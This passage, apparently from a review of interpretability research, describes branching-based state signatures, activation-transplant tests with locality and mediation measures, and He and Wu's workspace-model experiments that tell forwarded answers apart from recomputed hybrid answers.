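The transplant rules out the simplest alternative, a sufficient count at the final positions within the layers the researchers copied. A count could still be in other layers or spread over more positions. In Qwen3.8-27B, it could also be in the recurrent state, since copying a few residual-stream vectors doesn't erase what that state gathered from earlier positions. The researchers also tried adding the average difference between long and short records, but this left the short record at 3 to 5 tosses in Llama and 2 to 3 in Qwen3.8-27B. That failure rules out only the one direction they added.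 They acknowledge that the masking test can't detect a separate store for the weight, because it lowered the prediction and its weight together.

### States defined by all their futures

Sixteen coin tosses are only one kind of later input. A stricter standard comes from automata theory, where two states are the same if they lead to the same output for every possible later input. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapted this standard to language models, and Li and colleagues took their branching method from that work.

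The procedure starts with a prefix, such as a description of a small program and the values in its registers. The researchers save the model's state at the end of the prefix and only then choose what to ask. From the same saved state they branch into many continuations, each with a different operation $k$. For the program, these include executing the next step, verifying a value, copying a register and updating one. Because the model forms the state before it receives the operation, the state can't be tailored to the question. The answers to one operation form a probability distribution,

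$$\sigma_k(h) = p(y \mid x_{1:t},\, k)$$

and the distributions for all the operations together are the state's signature. To compare two states, the researchers average the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions:

$$\mathrm{FSD}(h,\hat h) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{JS}(\sigma_k(h)\,\|\,\sigma_k(\hat h))\big]$$

This divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, with a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in natural logarithms. Two states count as equivalent when the distance between them is near 0.

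Ma and colleagues built two kinds of pairs to check that the signature captures more than the current answer. Some pairs have the same current answer but different correct answers after later operations, and others describe the same situation in different wording. The tests covered programs, graphs of relations, and proofs, with 16 operations of each type for fitting and 4 held out. All the branches from one prefix stayed in the same split of the data, so no prefix used for fitting appeared in the test set.

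They then tested whether one compact code for the state serves all later operations or each operation needs its own. They compared four designs by the number of nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) needed to describe the held-out signatures, including a penalty for the design's complexity. The shared code gave the shortest description, by 0.216 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.294 in Llama-3-8B.

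That advantage is more in economy than in accuracy. States rebuilt from the shared code were on average 0.341 away from the originals in Qwen and 0.328 in Llama. If the researchers used natural logarithms here too, these distances are nearly half the maximum, so the code loses a good deal of the original state's effect. The other designs were slightly worse.

The selection method can also find sharing where there is none. On 16 small transformers with known designs, it identified 14 correctly but classified one network with separate codes as shared. That is one of the 12 networks without a purely shared code, an error rate of 8.3%, which exceeds the researchers' tolerance of 5%.

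### Matched sources and unrelated information

A short description doesn't show that the model uses the code, so Ma and colleagues transplanted the code between runs. They matched source and target on role in the task, type of task, difficulty, output length, layer, position and the length of the code vector. The control sources came from a different type of task, from random episodes with an intervention of matched size, or from the design with a separate code for each operation. Every control used the same target episodes, so easier targets can't explain a difference in scores.

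They scored the transplants on three measures. Suppose the target program has $A = 3$ and $B = 5$, and the transplant should change $A$ to 7, its value in the source. Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the intended change, here $A = 7$. Locality is the share of unrelated items, chosen in advance, that keep their old values, here $B = 5$. The third score falls when other material from the source, such as its names, appears in the output. A transplant that replaced the target's whole situation with the source's could score perfectly on target correctness but would fail on locality. The shared code had the best combined score.

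To find out whether the effect runs through the paths they had identified, the researchers blocked those paths and computed the share of the effect that disappeared:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

The identified paths accounted for 0.749 of the effect, while control paths matched for distance, rank and activation size accounted for 0.150. About a quarter of the effect therefore remains without the identified paths.

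Branching ensures that two states don't look alike only because the researcher asked one question, but an operation outside the bank might still separate them. The definition also conditions on the whole prefix $x_{1:t}$, which later tokens can attend to. A signature taken from an ordinary run therefore describes everything the model has stored about the prefix, including the vector $h$. This matters for the coin records, where the model's updates were determined by the rest of the prefix and not by the vectors at its end.

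### A transplant with three possible answers

A model's later computation can use a transferred state in different ways that lead to the same output. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a transplant in which each of these ways would lead to a different answer. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a limited shared store broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. He and Wu wanted to know whether a network built with such a store uses it as the theory describes.

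The main system, AFGW, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that communicate only through a shared workspace. One module can look up who holds each object, and another can look up where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. It computes each token in four rounds. In each round, the modules write packets of numbers to the workspace, and all the modules receive those packets in the next round.

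In the example's target run, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the source run, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers copy the holder module's packet from the source run into the target run. If the location module doesn't use the packet, the model should answer "room". If the packet contains the source run's finished answer and the module passes it on, the model should answer "kitchen". If the packet identifies Bill and the module looks him up in its own memory, the model should answer "hospital", which neither run gives without the transplant. He and Wu call this the hybrid answer.

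The researchers ran the test on four main models and on four others they had trained on a quarter as many sets of people, objects and places. The table pools 2,048 cases for each group. For the second group, the researchers generated new test worlds. No complete test world, and no set of people, objects and places in one, had appeared in that group's training data.

| Number of cases out of 2,048 | Smaller training set | Main models |
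|---|---|---|
| Correct answer without a transplant | 1,408 | 2,006 |
| Hybrid answer without a transplant | 227 | 9 |
| Hybrid answer after the transplant | 1,365 | 1,990 |
| Original output after restoring the queries | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Transplant's output from the queries alone | 2,044 | 2,047 |

The 1,365 hybrid answers look less impressive than the 1,990, but the models with less training data also made many mistakes on ordinary questions. In 1,920 cases, their output after the transplant matched what they gave when the researchers put the source's holders and the target's locations into one ordinary input. Most of the missing hybrid answers are therefore the models' usual errors. (The 2,048 cases come from 1,024 different inputs, each run on two models, so they aren't fully independent.)

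### Restoring and installing the queries

The copied packet arrives just before the location module's last memory lookup and can then affect the answer in two ways. It can change the module's queries, which select a record from its memory much as attention queries do. It can also directly enter the module's private state, which feeds into the output.

He and Wu separated these routes with two tests. In the restoration test, they kept the transplanted packet but restored the queries from the undisturbed target run, which blocked the route through the memory lookup and left the direct route open. With the smaller-data models, the original output returned in every case, so the transplant affected the output only by changing the queries. In the installation test, they kept the original packet and inserted only the queries that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the transplant's full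 output in 2,044 cases, so the changed queries were almost always enough. Many of these cases would have counted as successes anyway because the transplant hadn't changed the output. Both tests succeeded in 1,530 of the 1,534 cases where it had.

Either test alone could mislead, because necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. For example, an effect that required both the new packet and the new queries would pass the restoration test but fail the installation test.

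Two controls tested whether any change to the queries would have these effects. In the main models, random changes of the same size left 93 to 97% of the transplant's effect in place, whereas restoring the queries had removed it. The second control used another source, in which a third person holds the football. Installing the queries from that transplant made the smaller-data models give the third person's location in 200 of 272 cases, compared with 24 without intervention. The queries therefore specify which person to look up.

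### What an ordinary patch would have missed

He and Wu compared two models with the same architecture, in which the holder module could read both memories. They trained one with the location module's records scrambled, so that only the holder module could work out the answer, and the other with intact records. Both models answered at least 510 of 512 test questions correctly but failed most of them without the workspace.

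The researchers first patched both models with a source that differed from the target only in who held what, so the source's answer was also the hybrid answer. Both models switched to it in all 512 cases. When the target's, source's and hybrid answers all differed, the first model gave the source's finished answer in all 512 cases, and the second gave the hybrid answer every time. Accuracy, ablation and the ordinary patch had all failed to distinguish the first model, which passes on a finished answer, from the second, which works out the answer at the receiving end. Restoring the queries in the first model undid none of the changes, as expected if the effect never went through the memory lookup.

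A further variant had a second route between the two memories, and its training allowed it to rely on either. Its two trained models used the workspace even though they could manage without it. They lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was deleted, which would normally suggest that they hardly used it. But the transplant produced 76 and 134 hybrid answers, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size to the packet.

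In AFGW, the tests rule out a forwarded answer, a direct effect through the private state, and a general disturbance of the queries, because the researchers know every route between the modules. An ordinary transformer has many more routes, through the residual stream and the cache. The AFGW tests don't show how long a transferred packet would keep its influence. AFGW resets its private states and its workspace at every generated token, so it has no equivalent of the later coin tosses that could confirm or undo the transplant.

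He and Wu tried the method on one pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a place where they already knew how information passes. The model generates a name and, in a later turn, looks it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 of 128. They then restored and installed the attention weights at the answer position, rather than the queries used in AFGW, in the layers where that position attends to the table. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights. In the 57 cases without a hybrid answer, the original name may have reached the lookup by another route, since its token is probably still in the conversation.
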